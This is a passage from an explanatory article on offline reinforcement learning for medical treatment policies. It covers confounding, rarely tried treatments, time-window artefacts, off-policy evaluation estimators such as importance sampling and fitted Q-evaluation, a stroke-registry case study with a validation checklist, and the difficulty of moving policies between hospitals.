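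The curves look alike because sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest doses patients received, so a big difference from the recommendation usually meant a big dose. Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendation is therefore poor evidence that a policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues were testing their own policy rather than the AI Clinician's, but the data and design were very similar, and three members of the AI Clinician team were co-authors.

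Confounding can also arise from doctors' goals. When treatment has become futile, they may stop vasopressors and let the patient die in comfort. An agent trained as if every decision aimed at survival will misestimate the effect of stopping them. The AI Clinician team tried to exclude these patients by removing anyone who had received vasopressors, was no longer on them when the data ended and died within the next 24 hours.

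The filter misses some patients. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and compared its predictions with individual patients' notes. One man had a large lung tumour, which was not among the agent's variables. Twelve days after his data ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died soon afterwards. They simulated his treatment five times from his first state, with the agent choosing the doses, and the model predicted survival every time. Ji and colleagues point out that changing his fluids and vasopressors would have done little, because he was dying of lung cancer and pneumonia.

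### Treatments that doctors hardly ever tried

Even without confounding, small samples can mislead an agent that always picks the action with the highest estimate. Suppose a treatment has a true survival rate of 50% and doctors have tried it on two patients. There is a 25% chance that both survive, which would make the estimated survival rate 100%. With ten such treatments, the chance that at least one has an estimate of 100% is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

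If the records also include a standard treatment with a true survival rate of 70%, given to thousands of patients, the agent's estimate for it will be close to 70%. In 94% of datasets, the agent will still choose one of the ten rare treatments, because it estimates that treatment's survival rate at 100% when the true rate is 50%.

Requiring a minimum number of cases per treatment helps little if the minimum is small. If doctors had tried each of the ten rare treatments on five patients, a treatment would need only four survivors to beat 70%. Each has a 19% chance of at least four survivors, and the chance that at least one of the ten beats 70% is still 87%. With 50 patients each, that chance falls to about 1%.

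Ji and colleagues found a real case of this in their rebuilt AI Clinician. In one state, patients' readings were mostly normal, and doctors most often gave about 30 millilitres of fluid, roughly what it takes to keep a drip open, with no vasopressor. They did this 161 times, and the patient survived in 148 of them (92%). The agent instead recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a substantial dose of vasopressor. Doctors had chosen that combination six times in this state, and all six patients survived.

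If the aggressive treatment were as good as the usual one, there would still be about a 60% chance that all six patients would survive. If its true survival rate were only 85%, the chance would be 38%. The recommendation also applied to a woman who was recovering well from heart surgery. She had shown signs of fluid on the lungs and her doctors were gently removing fluid, but the agent would have started giving it again.

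Ji and colleagues found similar cases when they looked at the 100 states in which doctors had most rarely chosen the agent's preferred action. On average, the records for each state held about six examples of that action and about 155 of the most common one. In 99 of these states, doctors usually gave no vasopressor, but the agent recommended vasopressors in 87 of them, often in large doses. The 100 states accounted for about a quarter of the training data.

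Komorowski and colleagues replied to Jeter that in 513 of their 750 states, more than 5% of the patients had received the recommended action. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, 5% or fewer had, and the rule of five occurrences still let through cases like that of the six survivors.

Neural networks make the problem harder to control. The AI Clinician stored its Q-values in a table, so its designers could leave out any action with too few examples. A neural network calculates a Q-value for every combination of patient and dose, including combinations that no doctor ever chose. If it overestimates one of those, the records contain no data to correct it. This mistake is called extrapolation error, and it spreads to earlier states during training, as other overestimates do.

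### How much depends on the design

An agent's recommendations can also change for reasons unrelated to medicine. Gottesman and colleagues grouped their patients' readings into 100 clusters and trained a policy, then repeated the process four times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering. The treatments recommended in the four later runs agreed with those of the first run just 26% of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

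Two different doses may be about equally good for a patient, so low agreement does not prove that all the policies were bad. But in about three cases out of four, the recommendation depended on a random number, and a doctor could not know which version to trust. The AI Clinician team built 500 versions and kept the one with the best estimate. This does not remove the instability, and it could select a policy whose estimate was good by chance, although the team's test on a second database was a partial safeguard.

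The actions available to an agent also affect what it recommends. Gottesman and colleagues trained an agent to decide only when to intubate patients (insert a breathing tube). It recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did, because it had learned to recognise patients who needed more help and intubation was the only help it could give. When it could also choose fluids and vasopressors, it no longer recommended intubation more often than doctors did.

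Another flaw came from the way the records ended. Komorowski and colleagues had defended their model by simulating 2.5 million patient histories under the clinicians' policy. The simulated death rate was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and the average history lasted 14.51 windows, compared with 14.42. But Ji and colleagues found that the lengths were distributed differently, with the real histories clustered around a typical length and the simulated ones most often short.

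They traced this to patients who were still in intensive care when their data ran out, after 20 windows. The processed data moved these patients straight to a final state, "survived" or "died", as if they had left the unit at that moment. Since the model has no record of how long a patient has been in the unit, it learned that a patient in critical condition might leave at any time, even in the first few hours. Of the real histories that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9% ended with the patient still on vasopressors, compared with 52.8% when the agent chose the treatment in the simulation. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and monitor them before discharge, so the agent was optimising for outcomes that were artefacts of the model.

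### How time windows put effects before causes

Vasopressors act almost at once, but averaging readings over four-hour windows loses the order of events within each window. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is steady at 76 from 4 a.m. to 8 a.m., then falls to 74 at 8.30 and 50 at 9.00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 9.05, and the pressure recovers to 72 at 10.00 and 76 at 11.00. The average is 68 for the window from 8 a.m. to noon and 75 for the next one, both above the danger level of 65.

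| Version of events | Pressure before | Action | Pressure after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 50 | vasopressor | 72, then 76 |
| State and action from the same window | 68 | vasopressor | 75 |
| State from the window before the action | 76 | vasopressor | 68 |

In the second row, the "before" figure includes two readings from after the drug had started to work, so the treatment's effect appears to be part of the reason for giving it. Jeter and colleagues warned that when a crisis and its treatment fall within one window like this, an agent could learn that it is best to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

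Look-ahead bias occurs when the readings an agent uses to choose a treatment already reflect that treatment's results. Shifting the action index by one prevents this by pairing the readings from one window with the treatment in the next. Sun and Tang (2025) set up their data this way in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*. The agent then has to choose each treatment without seeing the results first, as it would at the bedside.

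The shift removes one error but allows another, as the last row of the table shows. The drug now follows a healthy pressure of 76, and the low reading that prompted the doctor to act falls in the next window, so the treatment seems to have lowered the patient's blood pressure.

Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, searched the records of intensive care patients on continuous insulin for glucose readings that led to a change in the insulin rate. When the reading and the change fell in the same time window, the resampled data reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases. These reversals were already common with one-hour windows and became more common as the windows got wider. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose and often merged several separate insulin decisions into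 one.

Shorter windows should therefore help. Sun and Tang trained sepsis policies with windows of one, two, four and eight hours on the same group of patients. The trend depended on the training method, but policies with one-hour and two-hour windows gave the best and most stable results overall. These results are estimates from past records, so they do not show that the policies would have helped patients. They suggest that nearly all earlier sepsis studies had used four-hour windows out of habit, without testing that choice well.

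### A trial on simulated patients

Researchers can use a simulator to train an agent on flawed records and then test how it treats virtual patients. Frost and colleagues used 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes from the UVA/Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal studies for automated insulin systems. They changed the simulator to vary the time between decisions at random, as happens on a ward. An agent already trained in the simulator produced the records, standing in for a competent doctor.

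They kept one copy of these records unchanged and resampled others into two-hour windows, four-hour windows and regular ten-minute steps. They then trained three kinds of agent on each copy and had them treat the virtual patients. One kind imitated the simulated doctor. The others used implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, two leading methods for offline learning.

Both Q-learning agents clearly outperformed the simulated doctor when they learned from the original records. They did worse when the records were resampled into ten-minute steps, and worse still with two-hour windows. With four-hour windows, all three kinds of agent did worse than the doctor whose records they had learned from. Resampling reduced performance by as much as 60%. Of the agents trained on resampled data, only some that used implicit Q-learning with ten-minute steps outperformed the doctor, and not by much.

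The ten-minute steps did not average readings or reverse the order of events. Frost and colleagues think the agents trained on these steps failed partly because they had learned to choose doses that could be corrected ten minutes later. When the next decision came after two hours, a dose chosen for ten minutes ran for the full two hours. Splitting one long decision into twelve short ones also gives small mistakes more opportunities to build up.

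Before the agents treated anyone, the researchers estimated their performance from the records alone, as developers of medical agents usually must. The estimates were reasonably accurate for agents trained on the original records. For agents trained on two-hour or four-hour windows, the estimated returns were 1.5 to 3 times the simulated doctor's, but these agents only matched the doctor or did worse. The estimates were too high because they were based on the same distorted records used to train the agents. Those records contained false sequences of events, and the estimates gave the agents credit for exploiting them.

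The size of the loss may not carry over to hospitals. In the simulator, the gaps between decisions did not depend on the patient's condition, whereas real doctors act sooner in an emergency. Hospital records also contain many more variables, which may make up for some of the information that averaging removes. Still, resampling is widespread. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had resampled their data, and 45 had tested their agents only on past records.

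A developer can avoid time windows by keeping the real times of decisions and discounting rewards by the time that has passed, so that a reward six hours away counts for less than a reward 30 minutes away. Mathematicians call this a semi-Markov decision process. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) presents a general way to convert existing offline methods to this form and applies it to dosing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Only one of the 50 studies in the review modelled irregular timing explicitly.

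### Staying close to what doctors did

Conservative offline methods deal with extrapolation by keeping the agent close to the treatments in its data. Sun and Tang used one such method, batch-constrained Q-learning, which estimates how likely a clinician would be to choose each action in a given state and rules out those with a probability below a chosen threshold. The agent then picks the remaining action with the highest Q-value. The same rule applies during training when the algorithm looks up the best action in the next state, so a rarely used treatment whose value is overestimated cannot inflate the values of earlier states.

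Suppose in some state doctors gave a low dose 60% of the time, a medium dose 37% and a high dose 3%, and the estimated values of these doses are 40, 45 and 80. An ordinary agent picks the high dose. With a threshold of 5%, the high dose is ruled out and the agent picks the medium dose. With a threshold of 50%, only the low dose is left, so the agent copies the most common practice. The threshold sets how far the agent may depart from what doctors did.

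Conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, the methods in the diabetes trial, have the same purpose. The first lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support, and the second avoids estimating values for actions outside the data during training. There is some evidence that such limits help most where data are poor. In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, the batch-constrained version was considerably more robust than two versions without the constraint, particularly on small or noisy datasets.

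A conservative agent cannot discover a treatment that nobody has tried. Gottesman and colleagues consider this limitation reasonable, because nobody could tell from past records whether such a treatment works. They recommend restricting agents to decisions supported by enough data and to policies similar to the doctors' own. The realistic aim, in their words, is to help clinicians "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

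None of this removes confounding. In the invented records above, 1,000 patients received the drug and 1,000 did not, so a threshold of 5% allows both choices. An agent without data on severity will still compare a death rate of 36% with the drug to 10% without it, and withhold a drug that saves lives. Ten times as many patients would make both rates more precise but would not remove the bias from the comparison.

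Conservative methods similarly fail to protect against distorted time windows. Both Q-learning methods in the diabetes trial were designed to stay close to the data, yet both performed worse than the simulated doctor with four-hour windows, and pure imitation did no better. The false sequences were a regular feature of the data, so staying close to it did not prevent the methods from learning them.

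Reducing confounding requires better information about why doctors chose each treatment. Gottesman and colleagues advise developers to check with clinicians that both the data and the state, which is a condensed version of the patient's history, include the information that guides clinicians' decisions. A randomised trial breaks the link between severity and treatment by assigning the drug at random.

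## Estimating a treatment policy's value without trying it on patients

A trial exposes patients to a policy that may be bad, and developers often have dozens of candidate policies. They therefore begin with off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's return from records collected under another policy, usually the clinicians' own practice. This is difficult because, when a patient's treatment differed from the new policy's recommendation, the records do not show what would have happened under the recommended treatment.

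### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling uses the recorded outcomes but gives patients different weights. A patient counts for more if the new policy was more likely than the clinicians to choose the treatment the patient received. Each decision contributes one factor to the patient's weight:

weight = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in state s, and b(a|s) is the same probability for the behaviour policy. There are two common ways to average the results:

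importance sampling = sum of (weight × return) / number of patients

weighted importance sampling = sum of (weight × return) / sum of the weights

Suppose clinicians give a high dose to a quarter of their patients, and the new policy would give it to everyone. There is only one decision, and the return is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so the average return is the survival rate. Patients who received the high dose have a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, and the others have a weight of 0. In a sample of 100 patients, 30 happened to receive the high dose and 27 of them survived. Ordinary importance sampling gives 4 × 27 / 100 = 1.08, a survival rate of 108%. The weighted form divides by the sum of the weights, 4 × 30 = 120, and gives 108 / 120 = 0.90.

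The impossible figure arises because 30 patients received the high dose instead of the expected 25. Such errors cancel out over many samples, so the ordinary estimate is unbiased, as Jiang and Li (2015) explain in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*. The weighted estimate is biased in small samples, but it varies less and approaches the correct value as the data grow. It also always stays within the range of returns in the data.

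Both forms require accurate values for b(a|s), which developers usually have to estimate from the records. Clinicians must also have chosen, at least sometimes, every treatment that the new policy might choose, and the state must include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Jiang and Li add that, as with any test of an agent, developers should not evaluate the policy on the patients they used to train it.

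### When only a few patients count

Weights multiply across decisions, which can make estimates unreliable for long treatments. Suppose a policy recommends a single treatment in each state, and clinicians choose that treatment 70% of the time at each of 13 steps. Only about 1% of patients (0.7¹³) then receive treatment that matches the policy throughout. Out of 1,000 patients, about ten get a weight of about 103 each. The rest get zero, even if their treatment differed from the policy in only one decision. One more death among the ten lowers the weighted estimate of the survival rate by about ten percentage points.

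Jiang and Li describe a standard way to calculate a guaranteed margin of error:

margin = range × √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

The range is the spread of values one patient can contribute, n is the number of patients, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. In this example the range is 103, so 1,000 patients and a 5% chance of error give a margin of ±4.4 for a survival rate that must lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the margin to ±0.05 would take about eight million patients. Jiang and Li note that such strict margins are usually too pessimistic, so researchers use approximations. Those approximations are hard to trust when the result depends on ten people.

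Those ten are also unlikely to be typical. At 70% agreement per step, 24% of patients with four decisions match the policy throughout, compared with 0.08% of those with 20. In theory the weights correct for this, because matching patients with long stays get far larger weights. But a sample may contain no such patients, and weighting can't correct for their absence.

Gottesman and colleagues found both problems in their sepsis records. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero under the learned policy. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even under a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common action, only 167 patients had a weight above zero, and their stays averaged six steps.

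Counting the patients with non-zero weights can still overstate how much information there is, because one of them may have most of the weight. A formula from the statistician Leslie Kish takes this into account:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 100 and the other nine have a weight of 1, the effective sample size falls to 109² / 10,009, or about 1.2, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that one patient's outcome.

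A common response is to soften the policy before evaluating it. The softened policy gives the recommended treatment 99% of the time, rather than always, and divides the remaining 1% among the alternatives. Every patient then has some weight, but often very little. With 25 possible actions, each alternative has a probability of about 0.04%. In the 13-step example, a patient whose treatment differed from the recommended one once, where clinicians gave that treatment 30% of the time, would have about a thousandth of the weight of a patient who matched throughout. The number of patients with non-zero weights rises to 1,000, but Kish's figure hardly changes.

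Softening the policy further makes more of the data useful, but the estimate then describes a policy nobody intends to use. Gottesman and colleagues suggest changing the policy itself, so that the agent offers clinicians several reasonable treatments and lets them choose. More of the recorded histories would then count towards the estimate.

### Fitting values instead of counting matches

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates Q-values for the policy and does not need any patient to match it throughout. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced it in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. It starts with arbitrary Q-values and calculates a target for every recorded step:

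target = reward + γ × Q(next state, the action the new policy would choose there)

A supervised learning model then learns to predict these targets from the recorded states and actions. Its predictions become the new Q-values, and the process repeats, usually for at least as many rounds as there are steps in an episode. The final estimate is the Q-value of the policy's action in each patient's first state, averaged over patients. Because the target does not use the highest Q-value in the next state, the method avoids the overestimates that taking this maximum causes in training.

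Suppose a policy gives every patient a drug on arrival, then stops it in patients who are stable at the next step and increases the dose in those who are unstable. In the records, 60% of the patients who received the drug on arrival were stable at the next step and 40% were unstable. Among these patients, 90% of the stable ones whose clinicians stopped the drug survived, as did 50% of the unstable ones whose clinicians increased the dose. The policy's estimated survival rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 74%.

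The 90% figure can include stable patients who received a different treatment on arrival, whom importance sampling would discard. Including them makes much better use of the data, but it assumes that stable patients are alike however they became stable. If some were stable because they had never been very ill, the estimate of 74% is too high.

The method also needs a network that can represent the true Q-values, and enough examples of the actions the policy chooses. Without those examples, it can make the same extrapolation errors as a learning agent. A related approach, model-based evaluation, learns how patients move between states and then simulates the policy. It has similar weaknesses. Jiang and Li warn that the bias in such methods is generally hard to measure from the data. A fitted estimate can be wrong even when it varies little between samples, whereas a poor importance sampling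 estimate often varies widely.

The doubly robust estimator combines the two approaches. It starts with a fitted prediction and uses importance weights to correct it:

value at this step = V̂(s) + ρ × [r + γ × (value at the next step) − Q̂(s, a)]

V̂(s) is the predicted value of following the new policy from state s, Q̂(s, a) is the predicted value of the action the patient received, and ρ is the weight factor for that decision. The part in square brackets is the prediction's error for that patient.

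In the high-dose example, suppose a model predicts an 80% survival rate for everyone who receives the high dose. Of the 30 who received it, 27 survived, three more than predicted. With a weight of 4, the correction is 4 × 3 / 100 = 0.12, and the estimate is 0.92. If the model had predicted 90%, the correction would have been zero. If it had predicted zero, the estimate would have been 1.08, the same as with ordinary importance sampling.

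The doubly robust estimator is so named because, when developers have to estimate both the Q-values and the clinicians' probabilities, its estimate is correct in large samples if either of the two is. With hospital records, both may be wrong. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that errors in estimating the clinicians' probabilities bias the result, and that the estimator still depends on the effective sample size. Even with perfect Q-values, the estimate can vary a lot if patients respond unpredictably to treatment. Thomas and Brunskill (2016) developed a weighted version in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, which reduces the variation but adds some bias.

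### Four sepsis policies that were hard to tell apart

Gottesman and colleagues tested these estimators on data from sepsis patients. They split the data at random 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and estimating its value on the other 20%. Death received a reward of −100 and survival +100, so every true value had to lie between the two. The unweighted estimates, including the doubly robust ones, varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider than this.

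The model-based estimates were much steadier, at around 70, but far too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, the clinicians' death rate of 21% corresponds to a value of about 30, and a death rate of zero corresponds to about 50. A value of 70 would require every patient to survive and the average stay to fall by about half.

They then used the weighted doubly robust estimator to compare the learned policy with the clinicians' policy, a policy that chose treatments at random and one that never treated anyone. The estimate for the clinicians' policy was precise because the data came from their own decisions, so every patient had a weight of 1. The learned policy appeared somewhat better than the clinicians', but the typical estimates for all four policies were close together, the estimates varied widely, and the estimator relied partly on the over-optimistic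 model. With weighted importance sampling, which doesn't use the model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared and the no-treatment policy had the highest estimated value. The cause was the same bias towards healthier patients that Komorowski and colleagues had described in their reply to Jeter.

Gottesman and colleagues regard the huge variation in the unweighted estimates as a warning about the weighted ones too. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps the estimate within a believable range, but it does not add data from more patients. If an estimator cannot distinguish a learned policy from random treatment, its result is not a good reason to prefer the learned policy to the clinicians' own decisions.

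### Choosing between candidate policies

Off-policy evaluation is more useful for ranking policies than for estimating their exact values, because ranking only requires getting the order right. Tang and Wiens (2021) tested this in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* using a sepsis simulator, where they could calculate each policy's true value. The simulated patients had four vital signs and might have diabetes, and the agent could give any combination of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation. The reward was 1 if the patient survived and −1 if the patient died.

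They trained 96 policies on 10,000 simulated patients, varying the network size, learning rate and training length. They then ranked the policies using another 10,000 patients and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows how well each ranking agreed with the true one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Method | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
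| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Model-based evaluation | 0.66 |
| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |
| Q-values from training | below 0.3 |

The weighted doubly robust estimator ranked the policies worse than either of the methods it combines, despite its theoretical advantages. Its top-ranked policy sometimes had a true value more than 0.5 below that of the best available policy. However, every method in the top four rows usually placed a policy close to the best among its first five. The Q-values from training ranked the policies poorly, as did the temporal-difference error, which Li and colleagues had found useful for choosing update rates in some simulated control tasks.

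Fitted Q-evaluation needs a lot of computation because it fits a new series of networks for each policy. Tang and Wiens therefore suggest using weighted importance sampling to pick a shortlist and fitted Q-evaluation to choose from it. With a shortlist of 24, this two-step procedure did at least as well as applying fitted Q-evaluation to all 96 policies. It was less reliable when they had only 500 patients to rank the policies.

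This is good evidence that developers should use off-policy evaluation to choose between versions of an agent instead of relying on default settings or training scores. It is weaker evidence about hospitals, because the simulator had no missing or inaccurate readings and the main data came from a simulated clinician who chose treatments at random, so every treatment was well represented. When the simulated clinician usually chose the best treatment, the selected policies were slightly worse.

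A method can rank policies well without accurately estimating how well the best one would do. The model-based method gave nearly every policy a value close to zero but put them in a reasonable order. Weighted importance sampling gave good policies scores across almost the whole range from −1 to 1. A developer could use either method to choose a candidate, but not to show that the candidate is better than current care.

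### A gain that disappeared in stroke patients

Rhee (2026) examines that stronger claim in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, using a Korean stroke registry of 129,033 patients in 20 hospitals. The agent chose drugs to prevent further strokes, soon after admission and again at discharge. It had six options, combining drugs that prevent blood clots with statins, which lower cholesterol, or giving neither. The main analysis used 44,894 patients admitted after the Korean guidelines changed in 2018.

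Rhee tested five families of algorithms and 14 reward designs, but not every combination. The families were three conservative offline methods, one that imitated the doctors, and a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Under a common reward, in a larger group that included earlier admissions, Rhee found no evidence that any of them did better than the doctors. The later comparison of rewards used only conservative Q-learning.

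Importance sampling was unusable. The effective sample size was 93.6 patients, or 0.21% of the total, and the largest weight was about 10¹⁵. The main cause was that doctors prescribed an anticoagulant (one type of clot-preventing drug) without a statin to only 2.5% of patients, while the agent recommended this treatment much more often. Long histories were not the cause, since each patient had only two decisions.

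Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. In about 450 training runs, the Q-values from training were 5 to 131 times higher than the fitted estimates. The fitted estimates may also be wrong, so this range shows how far the two methods disagreed, not the exact error. It still suggests that a study reporting only training Q-values could greatly exaggerate an agent's benefit.

The reward was based mainly on the patient's disability three months after the stroke, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). One version added a penalty if the patient got worse in the first 72 hours. The table gives the estimated gain over the doctors for different rewards.

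| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, three-month outcome | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| With penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Same, with prognosis removed from the three-month outcome | −0.0065 | −0.011 to −0.002 |
| Same, with prognosis removed from both parts | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |
| One-year outcome | +0.0133 | +0.006 to +0.020 |
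| One-year outcome, with prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.005 to +0.004 |

With the penalty, the gain of +0.0101 looked convincing, because a gain that large would be very unlikely if the agent were no better than the doctors (p = 0.0002). After Rhee removed the patients' baseline prognosis from both parts of the reward, the gain fell to +0.0025, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.291). Even the larger gain was medically small, at about 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, where one point is worth 0.167.

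### How prognosis gets into the reward

A patient who arrives with a severe stroke will probably be disabled three months later, whichever of the six treatments the doctors choose. The three-month outcome therefore largely measures how ill the patient was on arrival. Severity also affects which drugs doctors choose, so using this outcome as the reward creates what Rhee calls reward-embedded confounding.

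To remove the effect of illness severity from the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's disability score from 743 facts known without reference to treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The new reward was based on the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If one patient's predicted score is 4 and the actual score is 3, the patient did better than expected, and the new reward is +0.167. If another patient's predicted and actual scores are both 1, the new reward is 0. The original reward would have been higher for the second patient because that patient was less ill.

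With a perfect estimator, this change should not have affected the comparison, because the agent's policy and the doctors' policy are averaged over the same patients and subtracting a prediction for each patient lowers both values equally. The shrinking gain therefore suggests that the fitted Q-values had not fully separated severity from treatment, possibly because the agent's state contained only 421 features, far fewer than the prediction model used. Rhee's new reward also left out an extra penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery, so prognosis may not account for the whole drop in the gain. Either way, a gain that changes sign with the design of the reward is not a sound basis for treating patients.

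A standard check, the E-value, had not detected the problem. It measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. The gain of +0.0101 had an E-value of 18.37, which suggests that only an extremely strong unrecorded factor could have produced the gain. Rhee argues that the E-value does not cover this problem, because the severity was recorded and entered the estimate through the reward. The figure of 18.37 is also approximate, since there is no standard way to calculate an E-value for this kind of estimate.

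### Rhee's six checks

Rhee turned the experience into a checklist for other researchers.

| Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|
| Report fitted Q-evaluation, and do not rely on training Q-values alone if they are at least twice as high | They were 5 to 131 times as high |
| Use importance sampling only if the effective sample size is at least 10% of the patients | 0.21% |
| Calculate how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to explain the gain | Very strong, but the gain failed the next check |
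| Remove baseline prognosis from the reward and repeat the evaluation | The gain fell from +0.0101 to +0.0025 |
| Compare the result with methods that do not use reinforcement learning | They found no clinically meaningful gain |
| See whether patterns in subgroups hold up | A difference by stroke severity remained, but one between hospitals did not |

For the fifth check, Rhee fitted separate models to patients who had and had not received statins. The apparent benefit of statins fell by 75% after adjustment for prognosis, and the remaining benefit was too small to matter clinically. A direct analysis of further strokes caused by blocked arteries found no significant reduction for any of the treatments compared.

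Rhee also applied the checklist to three highly cited papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, and found that none reported fitted Q-evaluation or the last three checks, though the AI Clinician paper appeared the year before Le and colleagues introduced fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the checklist on other data, so thresholds such as 10% are better treated as rough guides.

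Rhee lists other limits. The patients came from large Korean hospitals that followed guidelines closely, which left the agent little room to improve on the doctors. Between the two decisions, 98.3% of the recorded features hardly changed, so the task was barely sequential. The adjustment for prognosis may also have removed up to 27% of any real treatment effect, although allowing for this did not produce a meaningful gain. Disability after three months is a weak measure of drugs meant mainly to prevent another stroke. The roughly 4,900 patients without a three-month score had been more severely ill on average.

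Rhee works for JLK Inc., a medical AI company in Seoul, and carried out the study as part of that job. The registry's rules prohibit publishing the patient data, so other researchers would have to apply for access to check the results.

### When different estimators agree

Zhao recommends that healthcare studies report several estimators, the effective sample size, uncertainty intervals and simple clinical baselines. Some studies already use more than one estimator. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent choosing ventilator settings in intensive care would do better if text copied from earlier notes was removed from the doctors' notes in its state. The policy's estimated value was higher with the cleaned notes under model-based evaluation, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance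 sampling and the weighted doubly robust estimator.

Agreement between these methods is useful because they have different weaknesses. Fitted Q-evaluation would probably not reproduce a result that came only from a few heavily weighted patients, and importance sampling might not reproduce one that came from a badly fitted network. But the four estimates are not independent, because they use the same patients, variables and reward, and the doubly robust estimator is built from the other methods.

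The tolerance for disagreement between two estimates also has to suit the size of the claimed gain. Rhee counted fitted Q-evaluation and a doubly robust estimate as agreeing if their gains differed by no more than 0.02, about twice the largest gain from the three-month rewards. They differed by 0.055 under the standard reward, which failed this test, and by 0.007 after the adjustment for prognosis, which passed. But 0.007 is still about twice the gain of +0.0033 that the estimates were supposed to confirm.

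Estimators can also all give exactly the same wrong value. The invented records of 2,000 patients in the explanation of confounding are an example. Clinicians gave a drug to 900 of 1,000 severe cases and 100 of 1,000 mild ones, and it lowered the death rate in both groups. Suppose developers want to evaluate a policy of giving the drug to everyone, but the records omit severity.

Clinicians then appear to have given the drug to half of all patients, more or less at random. Each patient who received it has a weight of 2, and the effective sample size is large, at 1,000. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust estimator all predict a death rate of 36% if everyone is treated and about 10% if nobody is. The true figures are 22% and 27.5%, so all three estimators wrongly favour treating nobody. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023)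 describes hidden confounding as likely in the MIMIC-III sepsis records too.

In *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026) prove that, for a single decision, a summary of patients' histories contains enough information to evaluate a policy if and only if patients with the same summary also have the same correct weight for each treatment. In the example, among patients who received the drug, mild cases should have a weight of 10 and severe cases about 1.1, but if the summary omits severity, both have a weight of 2. Once the summary has merged such patients, more data in the same form cannot recover the policy's true value. If the records include severity, importance sampling gives the correct death rate of 22% from the same 2,000 patients.

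## New hospitals, new patients and clinical trials

Even an accurate estimate of a policy's value applies only to the hospitals and years that supplied the records. External validation tests a system on data from a place or period that its developers did not use. This is fairly simple for a model that predicts deaths, because researchers can compare its predictions with the new hospital's records of who died. It is harder for a treatment policy, because the new records show only what happened under the treatments that local doctors chose.

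### Why policies are harder to move than predictions

Unlike a prediction, a treatment policy affects which states patients reach next. Suppose that at each step, the policy's choices move 10% of the patients who have so far stayed in recorded states into a combination of readings and doses that neither hospital has on record. After six steps, 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%, of patients have been in at least one such state. The policy's recommendations in those states are guesses, and the second hospital's records cannot be used to check them.

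Hospitals differ in whom they treat, what they record and how their doctors practise. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, with those in eICU, which pools records from intensive care units across the United States. The median organ-failure score at the start, which is higher for sicker patients, was 6 in Boston and 9 in eICU. Yet 32% of the eICU patients died, compared with 39% in Boston. An agent trained on the Boston data could therefore misjudge how dangerous a score of 9 is elsewhere.

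Some apparent differences between patients are probably differences in record-keeping. Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used the same two databases in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. Among the heart surgery patients, 62% in Boston had a recorded history of high blood pressure, compared with 27% in eICU, and 29% had a recorded previous heart attack, compared with 9% in eICU. The two groups were almost the same age, and just under half of each had at least one high glucose reading, so their cardiovascular health is unlikely to have differed so much. The agent in this study relies partly on an index of patients' other illnesses, so it could recommend different doses for identical patients if one hospital recorded fewer diagnoses.

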